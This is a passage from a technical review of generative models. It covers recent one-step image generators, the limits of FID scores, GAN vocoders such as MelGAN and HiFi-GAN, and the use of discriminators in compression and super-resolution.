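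*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, whose paired loss with two gradient penalties came up in the previous section, took the opposite approach in 2025 and removed components. Its authors argued that much of StyleGAN2 consisted of tricks that compensated for a badly behaved loss. They tested this step by step on FFHQ at 256×256, with a short training run for each version:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
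| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without the style design and other tricks | 12.46 |
| With the paired loss and both penalties | 11.65 |
| With residual networks | 9.95 |
| With further changes from modern convolutional networks | 7.05 |

The loss alone recovered little of the lost quality. It mainly kept training stable when a modern network replaced the old one, and the new network produced most of the gain. After full training, the final model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64×64, it reached 2.09 in one pass. These are small images, and the experiments did not cover text-to-image generation.

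### Tying each noise input to one image

Lin and colleagues, at ByteDance, tried to train a GAN with the standard transformer that diffusion models use. Training diverged even with the paired loss and both penalties. They argue that because the discriminator checks only whether the outputs as a whole match the data, and not which image each noise input should produce, the generator keeps drifting between equally good solutions. CycleGAN had the same problem when translating between horses and zebras.

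Suppose that the data are the numbers −1 and 1, equally often, and that the noise *z* comes from a bell curve centred on 0. A generator that turns negative *z* into −1 and positive *z* into 1 matches the data exactly, but so does one that does the reverse, and so do countless others. Adversarial flow models, first released in November 2025, single out one of them with an extra term in the generator's loss:

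$$L_{\text{ot}} = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{n}\lVert G(z) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of values in a sample, and the noise must have the same size as the data. In the example, the term is about 0.40 for the generator that keeps the sign and 3.60 for the one that reverses it. A theorem of optimal transport, the theory behind the earth mover's distance, guarantees that exactly one mapping from the noise to the data distribution has the lowest value of this term.

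On its own, the term would make the generator copy the noise, so Lin and colleagues reduce its weight during training. In a 100-epoch test, where an epoch is one pass through the training images, a constant weight gave an FID of 29.4 and a decreasing weight gave 8.51. In a 20-epoch test, leaving the term out gave FIDs above 170 at every penalty strength they tried, while the best setting with the term gave 54.

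On ImageNet at 256×256, Lin and colleagues' largest standard model reached an FID of 2.38 in one pass, compared with 3.43 for MeanFlow, a one-step model from the diffusion family. The two models have the same size and network design, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons between adversarial and diffusion models. Without guidance, the adversarial model scored 3.98 in one pass, while a flow-matching model, also without guidance, scored 8.30 after 250 passes. Lin and colleagues suggest that the discriminator measures image quality better than squared error, which doesn't reflect what a picture shows.

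They also made the generator deeper by running its 28 layers several times before producing an image. The FID was 2.08 with 56 layers and 1.94 with 112, slightly better than the 28-layer models that used the same computation to produce images in two steps (2.11) and four steps (2.02), respectively. They conclude that depth may limit the quality of one-step images more than the training method does. The discriminator takes extra memory, and each generator update of the 28-layer model needs about 1.9 times the computation of AlphaFlow, a rival one-step model. Training also still needs extra techniques to counter vanishing gradients, such as resetting the discriminator.

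A later GAN, CAT-H/2, did better, reaching an FID of 1.56 after 60 epochs of training while generating each picture in one pass. Many GANs, including GigaGAN, have the discriminator score intermediate pictures at several resolutions, on the assumption that the generator then sketches a picture and refines it. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, found that this was not happening. The discriminator scored each intermediate picture separately, so each could look realistic and still show something different from the final picture. The distance between an intermediate picture and the final one was often more than 80% of the final picture's magnitude. They added a penalty that pulls the intermediate pictures towards the final one, and trained CAT-H/2, their largest model, with it.

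### One-step models without a discriminator

Hyun and colleagues described a score of 1.56 as the best result for a one-step GAN or diffusion model trained from scratch, but their comparison left out two newer methods that use no discriminator and had better (lower) scores.

Some one-step models come directly from diffusion. A flow-matching model learns the velocity at which a noisy image should change at each moment, so it needs many small steps to produce an image. MeanFlow instead learns the average velocity over a whole interval, so it can go from noise to image in one step. *Improved Mean Flows* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reformulated MeanFlow's training as a more standard regression problem and reached an FID of 1.72 without a discriminator, a teacher model or a pretrained network to align with.

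Other methods compare batches of real and generated images directly. Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, move each generated sample towards real samples and away from other generated ones, then train the generator to produce the moved version. Their best published score with compressed images is 1.54. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, replaced Deng and colleagues' hand-designed movement with one based on optimal transport. Each training step of their method, W-Flow, goes as follows:

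1. Generate a batch of images, and draw a batch of real ones and a second batch of generated ones.
2. Compute the cheapest plan for moving the generated batch onto the real batch. For each generated image *x*, take the average of the real images that the plan assigns to it, *T*<sub>real</sub>(*x*).
3. Do the same with the second generated batch to get *T*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*).
4. Move *x* by *T*<sub>real</sub>(*x*) − *T*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*), and train the generator to produce the moved image from the same noise.

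If the generator matches the data, the two averages agree and the movement stops. Step 3 needs a second generated batch. When Han and colleagues used only one, each image matched itself, and the FID in a short test worsened from 7.08 to 17.57. The largest W-Flow model reached an FID of 1.29 in May 2026.

Two methods from October 2026 improved on this. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, first train a network to remove a fixed, high level of noise from images, which makes it much easier to then train it as a one-step generator with a transport loss. Their Priming model reached 1.19 with roughly a tenth of the computation of comparable methods. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026), a follow-up in November, confirmed that the released models reproduce their reported scores. Liang, Huang and Ling (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training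 Dynamics Action*, choose among transport plans according to how easily the generator can learn the movements, and their method, TDAC, reached 1.05.

The table gives published FIDs on ImageNet at 256×256, mostly as Liang and colleagues and Hyun and colleagues list them. A "feature network" is a pretrained, frozen network whose features help train the generator.

| Model | Date | Discriminator | Feature network | Passes | FID |
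|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 2018 | Yes | No | 1 | 6.95 |
| Guided diffusion | 2021 | No | Classifier only | 500 | 4.59 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2.30 |
| GigaGAN | 2023 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 3.45 |
| Adversarial flow, 28 layers | Nov 2025 | Yes | Classifier only | 1 | 2.38 |
| Improved MeanFlow | Dec 2025 | No | No | 1 | 1.72 |
| Drifting | Feb 2026 | No | Yes | 1 | 1.54 |
| CAT-H/2 | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.56 |
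| W-Flow | May 2026 | No | Yes | 1 | 1.29 |
| Priming | Oct 2026 | No | Yes | 1 | 1.19 |
| TDAC | Oct 2026 | No | Yes | 1 | 1.05 |

Few-step models score in the same range as one-step models. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports an FID of 1.11. Lin and colleagues note that many of the leading few-step models still rely on adversarial training or similar methods for final refinement.

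### What the scores can and cannot show

The table shows that a one-step image generator no longer needs a discriminator, and that one-step models now have far lower FIDs than the diffusion model that overtook BigGAN. It does not isolate the effect of the discriminator, because the models also differ in size, training time, guidance and network design. Most of them, including CAT and W-Flow, generate a compressed version of the image, which a separate autoencoder turns into pixels. Such autoencoders are usually trained with a discriminator.

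The same model can also get different scores in different evaluations. Park and colleagues scored several models with the same software and got 1.33 for W-Flow and 1.74 for improved MeanFlow. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.82 for improved MeanFlow. Guidance settings affect scores much more. In *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a small MeanFlow model had an FID of 113 in one step with strong guidance and 10 with a guidance scale of 1.

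More seriously, FID no longer measures realism at this level. Yang and colleagues found that 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set score 1.68 against the training set, so several generators in the table score better than real photographs. To show how little this means, they trained a one-step generator to minimise the Fréchet distance itself and reached 0.72, but the versions with the lowest FID did not make the best-looking pictures.

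They proposed averaging the distance over six different feature networks, scaled so that real validation photographs score 1. On this measure, the Drifting model scores 10.92, although its FID of 1.53 is better than that of the real photographs. Using several networks can also change how models rank. In a similar test with five networks, Park and colleagues found that improved MeanFlow scored better than W-Flow (9.75 against 11.07), although improved MeanFlow has the worse FID. Neither comparison includes a GAN, so it is not clear how CAT or the adversarial flow models would rank.

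In April 2026, human judges in Yang and colleagues' study still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images. By July, *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reported a one-step model that beat a reference set of real photographs in the paper's preference comparison. Scores on the six-network measure have also improved, from 1.89 in Yang and colleagues' work to 1.45 in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026).

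The low recall of BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL shows that variety needs a separate check. Models without a discriminator can also lack variety. Park and colleagues found that Drifting and W-Flow get much of theirs from an extra random style input, an idea borrowed from StyleGAN. When that input was fixed, changing the main noise input barely changed the picture.

The table is also weak evidence about other kinds of data. Drifting, W-Flow, Priming and TDAC all measure the distance between images with the features of a frozen network trained on images. That network does part of the discriminator's job by determining which differences count. Such networks are plentiful for photographs, but many other kinds of data have no equally good one, and Park and colleagues list this dependence as an open problem. A GAN can learn its features from the data alone, as BigGAN and R3GAN do, though CAT also uses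 a frozen network.

*AdvFD* (2026) describes "Fréchet hacking", a weakness of training on frozen features in which the generator keeps improving on those features but improves much more slowly on others. The paper proposes keeping the frozen networks and adding an adversarial part that continues to learn as the generator changes.

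## What did it take to make it work for sound?

The first GANs for sound adapted designs from image models and produced noisy audio. Quality rose sharply once researchers built discriminators around the repeating patterns in sound and added losses that compare recordings roughly as people hear them. By 2020, a GAN could turn a compact description of speech into a waveform that listeners rated almost as highly as the original recording. Diffusion and flow-matching models have since become strong alternatives to GANs, and some of the best recent systems combine flow matching with a discriminator.

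### How a waveform differs from an image

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, usually 16,000 or more for each second. DCGAN's 64×64 pictures have 4,096 pixels, and the same number of readings would cover only about a quarter of a second of sound. Sound also has structure on timescales from roughly 0.1 milliseconds to 100 seconds, according to *GANSynth* (Engel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019).

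Unlike most pictures, sounds with a pitch repeat themselves. In *Adversarial Audio Synthesis*, Donahue, McAuley and Puckette (2018) looked for the patterns that account for most of the variation in small patches of photographs and short slices of speech. In photographs, these were mainly differences in brightness, gradients and edges, while in speech they were waves of different frequencies. At 16,000 readings per second, one cycle of a 440 Hz tone (the A above middle C) takes about 36 readings, so a filter five readings wide covers only a small part of it. A single speech sound can last over 100 milliseconds, or more than 2,200 readings at 22,050 per second.

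Sound also has *phase*, the position of a wave within its cycle, which has no close equivalent in pictures. If one copy of a steady tone starts half a cycle after another, the two sound the same, but every reading in one has the opposite sign to the matching reading in the other. A loss that compares them reading by reading gives a large error, and their average is silence. Yet listeners easily notice irregularities in phase within a tone, so a generator can start a tone at any phase but has to keep it consistent from cycle to cycle.

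Many systems work with a *spectrogram*, a picture of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. To compute it, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures the strength (magnitude) and phase of each frequency in each frame. A *mel-spectrogram* keeps only the magnitudes and groups them into bands, often 80, based on how human hearing separates pitches. It is much smaller than the waveform, but it lacks the phase and the fine detail of the magnitudes.

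### Image designs applied to sound

Donahue and colleagues adapted DCGAN to raw waveforms. Their model, WaveGAN, replaces DCGAN's 5×5 filters with filters 25 audio samples long, and each layer makes the signal four times as long instead of doubling an image's width and height. An extra layer brings the output to 16,384 samples, just over a second of sound. They also dropped batch normalisation and trained with WGAN-GP, because the other GAN losses they tried had failed.

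Layers that enlarge their input tend to leave a regular pattern in the output. In a picture it looks like a faint checkerboard, which the discriminator can learn to reject because photographs rarely contain one. In sound it is a pitched noise, close to the note B in WaveGAN, and real recordings can contain the same frequencies. But the noise always occurs at the same phase, so the discriminator can recognise generated clips by that alone and give the generator little useful guidance. To prevent this, WaveGAN uses *phase shuffle*, which shifts the output of each discriminator layer by a random number of positions, up to *n* in either direction.

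On recordings of the spoken digits zero to nine, phase shuffle with *n* = 2 raised WaveGAN's Inception Score, computed with an audio classifier, from 4.12 to 4.67. Real test recordings scored 8.01. Donahue and colleagues also trained SpecGAN, which applies DCGAN to spectrograms without phase and then estimates the phase with a standard algorithm. Listeners identified the digit in 66% of SpecGAN's clips, 58% of WaveGAN's and 95% of real ones. They rated sound quality at 1.9 out of 5 for SpecGAN, 2.3 for WaveGAN and 3.9 for real recordings. The estimated phase may explain SpecGAN's poor sound. *Deep generative models for musical audio synthesis* (2020), a survey, also reports that early attempts to replace images with spectrograms, with the rest of the design largely unchanged, produced extremely noisy results.

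Engel and colleagues had the generator produce the phase as well, in a form that suits an image network. If frames start every 16 milliseconds (256 readings at 16,000 readings per second), a 440 Hz tone completes 7.04 cycles between one frame and the next, so its phase advances by 0.04 of a cycle, or 14.4 degrees. For a 450 Hz tone, the advance is 72 degrees. The values in a picture of the phase therefore drift and wrap around at a different rate for every frequency, but the advance stays constant while the tone lasts. GANSynth generates this advance, known as the *instantaneous frequency*, so a steady tone appears as a solid band.

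Researchers trained progressive GANs with several forms of output on 70,379 four-second notes from acoustic instruments. Listeners then compared pairs of notes, making 800 comparisons for each model.

| Source of the notes | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 549 |
| Magnitude and instantaneous frequency, mel scale | 485 |
| WaveNet (autoregressive) | 359 |
| Magnitude and instantaneous frequency | 308 |
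| Magnitude and phase | 225 |
| WaveGAN | 216 |

The three GANSynth rows use the same kind of network, so the representation accounts for most of the difference. The best version made a four-second note in 20 milliseconds, while WaveNet took almost 18 minutes. But the notes were isolated and aligned, and the generator did not reproduce their full variety. Engel and colleagues sorted the notes into 50 clusters and found that the generator's share of notes differed significantly from the training data's in 29 of them. The same comparison gave 2 clusters for real notes and 46 for WaveNet.

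Nistal, Lattner and Richard (2020), in *Comparing Representations for Audio Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested raw waveforms and several kinds of spectrogram with a similar progressive GAN. They got the best results from magnitude with instantaneous frequency and from complex-valued spectrograms, which also preserve the phase.

### MelGAN and the feature-matching loss

GANs' main success with sound has been as vocoders. Text-to-speech systems usually use one network to turn text into a mel-spectrogram, then a vocoder to turn that into a waveform. The spectrogram already determines the words, voice and melody, so the vocoder doesn't have to invent them.

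In *MelGAN*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2019) built a vocoder whose generator lengthens the spectrogram 256-fold in four stages. The generator has no random input, because adding one made little audible difference. Three discriminators of the same design judge the waveform at full, half and quarter resolution. Averaging neighbouring readings to lower the resolution removes high frequencies, so each discriminator specialises in a different frequency range. Each scores overlapping windows of sound, much as pix2pix's discriminator scores patches of a picture.

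Comparing the output with the original recording reading by reading, as pix2pix does with pixels, made the sound worse. You, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Vocoder*, point out that small shifts in time change a speech signal drastically, which makes such a loss hard to use. MelGAN instead relies on a *feature-matching loss*, which compares the two recordings inside the discriminator:

$$L_{\text{FM}}(G; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,s)}\left[\sum_{i} \frac{1}{N_i}\,\lVert D^{i}(x) - D^{i}(G(s))\rVert_1\right]$$

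Here *s* is the mel-spectrogram, *x* is the real recording, $D^i$ is the output of the discriminator's *i*-th layer and $N_i$ is the number of values in it. The loss is a reconstruction loss with a learned measure of similarity, and it pushes the generator to produce a waveform that matches the spectrogram. MelGAN weights it 10 times as heavily as the adversarial loss.

Several techniques from image GANs did not work for sound. Instance normalisation, which pix2pix uses, washed out pitch information and made the sound metallic. In listening tests on short training runs, MelGAN's mean opinion score was 3.09. Adding a loss on the raw waveform lowered it to 2.59, removing the window-based discriminators to 2.29, and using spectral normalisation to 1.33.

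After full training, MelGAN still lagged in quality, scoring 3.61 compared with 4.05 for WaveNet, 4.11 for WaveGlow and 4.52 for the recordings. But it was far smaller and faster than WaveGlow, an invertible network trained by maximum likelihood. MelGAN had 4.3 million parameters to WaveGlow's 88 million, and it produced 2.5 million readings per second on a GPU, about 11 times as many.

### HiFi-GAN's multi-period discriminator

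Kong, Kim and Bae (2020) closed most of that gap with HiFi-GAN. They argued that speech consists of waves with many different periods, so the discriminator should examine those periods directly. They kept MelGAN's three-resolution discriminator, calling it the *multi-scale discriminator*, and added a *multi-period discriminator* with five parts, one for each period *p* = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11.

Each part folds a waveform of length *T* into a grid with *T*/*p* rows and *p* columns. Suppose that a wave repeats every three readings, with the values 0, 5, −5, and that the generator makes one mistake, so that the ninth of twelve readings is −2 instead of −5. With *p* = 3, the grid is:

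| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0 | 5 | **−2** |
| 0 | 5 | −5 |

The filters are only one column wide, so they compare readings that lie exactly *p* apart. A perfect wave gives constant columns here, so the mistake stands out in the third column. With *p* = 2, the first column is 0, −5, 5, 0, −2, 5, and the same mistake is harder to detect because the correct values also vary.

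One second of speech at 22,050 readings folds into grids of 11,025×2, 7,350×3, 4,410×5, 3,150×7 and, with five extra readings added, 2,005×11. Folding keeps every reading, so the generator receives a gradient for the whole waveform. The periods are prime numbers to limit overlap. With periods of 2 and 4, for example, all the readings in a column of the wider grid would also share a column in the narrower one. Replacing the primes with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 lowered the MOS from 4.10 to 3.90.

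Kong and colleagues also tested the two discriminators as plain classifiers. They generated 40,000 sine waves, labelled a small share of the frequencies as false, and checked whether each discriminator could learn which ones. With 1% of the frequencies false, the multi-period discriminator classified 97% of new waves correctly and the multi-scale one 81%. With 0.1% false, the multi-period discriminator classified 85% correctly and the multi-scale one 50%, which is no better than guessing. The multi-scale discriminator averages the signal, which smooths away high frequencies and can make quite different signals look alike, while the multi-period discriminator folds the signal without averaging it.

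The generator's training objective combines three losses. There are eight discriminators in all, five for the periods and three for the scales, and each contributes an adversarial loss and a feature-matching loss:

$$L_G = \sum_{k=1}^{8}\Big[L_{\text{adv}}(G; D_k) + 2\,L_{\text{FM}}(G; D_k)\Big] + 45\,L_{\text{mel}}(G)$$

The adversarial losses use squared errors instead of logarithms, to keep the gradients from vanishing:

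$$L_{\text{adv}}(D; G) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,s)}\big[(D(x) - 1)^2 + D(G(s))^2\big], \qquad L_{\text{adv}}(G; D) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(D(G(s)) - 1)^2\big]$$

Each discriminator minimises its own adversarial loss, which pushes its score towards 1 for real recordings and 0 for generated ones. The third loss compares mel-spectrograms, with φ as the function that computes one from a waveform:

$$L_{\text{mel}}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,s)}\big[\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(G(s)) \rVert_1\big]$$

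A mel-spectrogram contains no phase, so this loss does not penalise a waveform for differing in phase from the original, as a direct comparison of raw readings would. It also stabilises training from the early stages. Its weight of 45 does not make it 45 times as influential, because the losses differ in scale.

To measure the contribution of each component, Kong and colleagues removed them one at a time from the third and least expressive of their three generators, then had listeners rate the results:

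| Version | MOS |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.57 |
| Full HiFi-GAN | 4.10 |
| Without the multi-period discriminator | 2.28 |
| Without the multi-scale discriminator | 3.74 |
| Without the mel-spectrogram loss | 3.25 |
| With a simpler generator | 3.92 |

The margins of error are below 0.1, so every drop is clear. Removing the multi-period discriminator lowered the score by 1.82 points, about ten times as much as simplifying the generator did. Adding it to MelGAN raised that model's score from 2.88 to 3.35.

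In the main comparison, the largest HiFi-GAN had a MOS of 4.36, just below the 4.45 of real recordings and above WaveNet's 4.02 and WaveGlow's 3.81. It produced speech 168 times faster than real time on a GPU. The fastest version scored 4.05 and ran 1,187 times faster than real time on a GPU and 13 times faster on a laptop's processor. For speakers not in the training data, HiFi-GAN scored 3.77 and the real recordings 3.79. With spectrograms from a text-to-speech model, it scored 3.91 at first, because those spectrograms were noisy. Further training on them raised the score to 4.18, compared with 4.23 for real speech.

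### Where the knowledge of sound sits

If sound quality depends mainly on the discriminators and losses, the choice of generator should matter little. You et al. tested this by training six generators with HiFi-GAN's discriminators, losses and settings. The generators differed in design and ranged from 0.93 million to 93 million parameters. Two took random noise along with the spectrogram, and the other four took only the spectrogram.

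Each generator received 600 ratings for speech made from real spectrograms. Scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.03, with margins of error of about 0.07, and real recordings scored 4.13. MelGAN's older generator scored 4.00 and HiFi-GAN's scored 3.99, so MelGAN's earlier lower scores came from its training setup rather than its generator.

The two studies suggest that most of the knowledge about sound is built into the training objective. The folding encodes that speech repeats, and the mel scale encodes how people hear. This fits the theory of the neural net distance, in which the discriminator's architecture determines which differences the generator has to remove. However, You and colleagues used the same discriminators and losses throughout, so their study does not show how much each contributes. The generators also differed on an automatic measure of distortion when given real spectrograms,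 with the largest doing best. All the recordings came from one speaker.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *BigVGAN*, found that the generator matters more for unfamiliar sounds. They replaced its usual activation function, the simple nonlinear step after each layer, with one that has a built-in repeating part:

$$f_\alpha(x) = x + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sin^2(\alpha x)$$

Training adjusts α, which sets the frequency of the repetition. A filter then removes frequencies too high for the waveform to represent, which would otherwise appear as audible artefacts. Lee and colleagues trained the generators on speech alone and tested them on music. Listeners rated how similar the output was to the original on a scale from 1 to 5. Among generators of equal size, the full design scored 4.20, the version without the filter 4.15, and the version without either change 4.12. Enlarging the full design from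 14 million to 112 million parameters raised its score to 4.26, while real recordings scored 4.57. On clean speech in unfamiliar languages, the large model scored only slightly higher than HiFi-GAN (4.41 against 4.39). Building knowledge of sound into the generator thus helps mainly when the test material differs from the training data.

Vocoding also avoids one of the main weaknesses of GANs, their tendency to lose variety, because the mel-spectrogram leaves the vocoder to generate mostly phase and fine detail, and listeners accept many versions of these. For one second of speech, or 22,050 readings, the vocoder receives a mel-spectrogram of about 86 frames with 80 values each, or nearly 6,900 numbers. GANSynth, by contrast, had to create 64,000 readings from 256 random numbers and a pitch label. Lee and colleagues say the strong conditioning on the mel-spectrogram let them train with batches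 of 32, while image GANs used about 2,000.

Strong conditioning does not make training stable, though. The large BigVGAN collapsed within a few thousand steps, which Lee and colleagues prevented by halving the learning rate and limiting the size of the gradients. Spectral normalisation again made the sound worse. HiFi-GAN's success is therefore weak evidence that a GAN can generate speech or music from random numbers alone, where it would have to supply the variety itself.

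### Competition from flow matching and diffusion

GANs remain strong vocoders, but they no longer have a clear lead in quality. In *Flow2GAN*, Yao, Kang and colleagues (2025) train a network first with flow matching, then as a GAN generator against the multi-period discriminator and another that works on spectrograms at several resolutions.

Yao and colleagues changed the flow-matching stage to suit sound. Ordinary flow matching predicts the difference between the data and the noise, so in a silent passage the network has to reproduce the noise exactly to cancel it. They had the network predict the clean sound directly, so that in a silent passage it only has to output silence. They also gave more weight to errors in quiet parts of the spectrum, because listeners notice those errors more.

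They compared the result with the released versions of earlier vocoders on English speech. Speeds are multiples of real time for batches of 16 one-second clips.

| Vocoder | Training | MOS | Speed on GPU | Speed on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVGAN | GAN | 4.33 | 70 | 0.2 |
| BigVGAN-v2 | GAN, much more data | 4.59 | 70 | 0.2 |
| Vocos | GAN | 4.38 | 6,441 | 388 |
| WaveFM, 1 step | Flow matching, distilled | 3.76 | 226 | 0.6 |
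| PeriodWave-Turbo, 4 steps | Flow matching, then GAN | 4.38 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Flow2GAN, 1 step | Flow matching, then GAN | 4.39 | 852 | 4.9 |
| Flow2GAN, 4 steps | Flow matching, then GAN | 4.58 | 228 | 1.4 |

BigVGAN-v2, the successor to BigVGAN, and four-step Flow2GAN are tied at the top, and most margins of error are between 0.1 and 0.2. Specialised GPU code raises BigVGAN-v2's speed to 122 times real time. Vocos, a GAN that predicts a spectrogram and converts it to a waveform with a fixed formula, is by far the fastest. But listeners rated its output less similar to the original recordings (4.10 out of 5, compared with 4.60 for four-step Flow2GAN).

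The flow-matching stage also saved training time. Yao and colleagues trained the same kind of network purely as a GAN for 156 hours, and it scored 3.92 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5. Fifty hours of flow matching followed by less than three hours of GAN training gave a one-step model that scored 4.20. A model trained with flow matching alone scored 3.47 with two steps, so the short GAN stage still improved quality a great deal.

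The ranking changes when the spectrograms come from a text-to-speech model instead of a real recording. BigVGAN-v2 then scored 3.70 on an automatic prediction of listeners' ratings, below the original BigVGAN's 4.05 and four-step Flow2GAN's 4.18. Yao and colleagues suspect that BigVGAN-v2 had overfitted to spectrograms of real speech.

In *BridgeVoC*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that their diffusion vocoder gives better results than leading GAN vocoders with four steps, and also with one step after distillation. It starts the diffusion process from a rough spectrogram reconstructed from the mel-spectrogram instead of from pure noise, which leaves less for the model to generate.

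Zhou, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *WaveNeXt 2* by training closely related versions of one generator design as a GAN and as a diffusion model. Both versions refine the waveform in four passes. The ratings in the table are automatic predictions, and real speech scores 4.11.

| Model | Predicted rating | Speed on GPU | Speed on one CPU core | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
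| WaveNeXt 2, GAN | 4.04 | 152 | 5 | 410 |
| WaveNeXt 2, diffusion | 3.87 | 61 | 6 | 32 |
| HiFi-GAN | 4.05 | 91 | 1.25 | 270 |

Adversarial training gave better speech but took almost 13 times as long. Zhou and colleagues recommend the GAN version where quality matters most and the diffusion version where computing resources are limited.

Live calls impose a stricter limit because the system cannot wait for future sound. In *Towards Real-Time Generative Speech Restoration with Flow-Matching*, Hsieh and Braun (2025) studied how to repair, with a delay of only 20 milliseconds, speech damaged by noise, echo or lost data. They trained the same network design with flow matching and as a GAN, and flow matching did no better and sometimes worse. The GAN preserved the speech better but left more background noise. For the smaller network, extra flow-matching steps made the output worse and caused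 a speech recogniser to get more words wrong. The best system overall was a flow-matching network with 53 million parameters, but it also used future sound, so it cannot be used for live calls.

In *PhaseGAN*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a discriminator only for the part of the task that has many right answers. They reason that the mel-spectrogram largely determines the magnitudes, so one network learns these with a squared error. Phase is missing from the input, and many different phases sound the same, so a second network learns it with an adversarial loss and a loss on the resulting spectrogram. The adversarial loss is the paired one, with R1 and R2 penalties, that R3GAN uses for images. In a comparison on single-speaker recordings, listeners rated PhaseGAN, which has 1.6 million parameters, highest, ahead of models including HiFi-GAN, Vocos and the much larger BigVGAN.

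## Why are discriminators used to train image and audio compressors?

A compressor's encoder turns a picture or recording into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the original from that code. The code is too short to record everything, so many different originals share the same code. If training penalises only the distance from the original, the decoder does best by producing a compromise between all those originals, which looks blurred or sounds muffled. Real data don't contain such compromises, so a discriminator can learn to detect them.

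### Averaging under squared error

Suppose that a row of six pixels contains one edge between black (0) and white (1), and that the code doesn't record exactly where. The original is equally likely to be 0 0 1 1 1 1 or 0 0 0 0 1 1, so only the third and fourth pixels are in doubt. If the decoder gives one of them the value *v*, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - v)^2$$

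The slope of this expression is 2*v* − 1, which is zero at *v* = ½, so the best output is 0 0 ½ ½ 1 1, with a grey band that neither original contains. Its total squared error is always 0.5, half the average for either sharp row, which has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half. For any data, the output with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible originals, because the expected error equals the variance of those originals, which the decoder cannot reduce, plus the squared distance between the output and their mean.

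In sound, the uncertainty is often about timing. Two copies of a tone cancel when averaged if they are half a cycle apart, which at 8,000 Hz is a delay of only a sixteenth of a millisecond. The same delay shifts a 100 Hz tone by about two degrees of its cycle, so averaging hardly changes it. Averaging therefore removes the high frequencies first, which muffles the sound.

Other distances have different problems. If one of the two edges is slightly more likely, minimizing the expected absolute error always produces the more likely row, and the other never appears. For sound, a loss on the magnitudes in a spectrogram avoids the cancellation but does not constrain the phase. Audio compressors (codecs) trained only on such losses usually produce a buzzing noise, according to *FlowDec* (2025).

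### Sharpening small photographs

Super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small photograph, has the same problem, since many detailed pictures shrink to the same small one. Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, shrank photographs to a quarter of their width and height and trained a network to restore them. They first trained it on squared error, then continued with a discriminator. The result, SRGAN, has the loss

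$$L = L_{\text{content}} + 0.001\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

The content loss compares the output with the original, either pixel by pixel or through the features of VGG, a network trained to classify pictures. The table gives results for 14 test photographs, including average ratings from 26 people on a scale from 1 to 5. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures squared error on a logarithmic scale, and higher values mean less error.

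| Content loss | Discriminator | PSNR | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | 28.49 | 2.98 |
| Pixels | Yes | 26.92 | 3.43 |
| Early VGG features | No | 27.19 | 3.15 |
| Early VGG features | Yes | 26.44 | 3.57 |
| Deep VGG features | Yes | 26.02 | 3.72 |
| Original photographs | | | 4.32 |

With both kinds of content loss, the discriminator made the pictures less accurate but more convincing. On another 100 photographs, SRGAN had a lower PSNR (25.16 against 25.94) than bicubic interpolation, a simple enlargement formula, but people rated SRGAN's pictures 3.56 and the formula's 1.47.

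### The perception–distortion trade-off

The problem these ratings show is not specific to squared error, so a better distance measure would not reliably make the discriminator unnecessary. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that even if a distance measure reproduces the right distribution for one kind of data, an arbitrarily small change to the data can make it fail.

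They separate two properties of a system that receives incomplete information about an original *X* and outputs $\hat{X}$. *Distortion* is the average distance between each output and its own original, $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})]$. *Perceptual quality* is the distance between the distribution of all outputs and the distribution of all originals, whichever output belongs to which original. If that distance is total variation, it gives the best possible success rate of an observer who has to tell outputs from originals, which is ½ + ½ *d*. The trade-off is the function

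$$P(D) = \min \big\{\, d(p_{\text{out}}, p_{\text{orig}}) \,:\, \text{distortion} \le D \,\big\}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{orig}}$ are the distributions of outputs and originals, and the minimum covers every system that works from the same incomplete information, such as a small photograph or a code. *P*(*D*) is the smallest distance between the two distributions that any system can reach with a distortion of at most *D*.

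For the row of six pixels, the function can be worked out exactly.

| Decoder's output | Distortion | Total variation | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the grey average | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| Half the time the average, otherwise a random sharp row | 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Always a random sharp row | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Always the same sharp row | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |

The first three decoders lie on the curve, which here is the straight line *P*(*D*) = 2 − 2*D*. The last lies above it because it is as inaccurate as the random choice but easier to detect.

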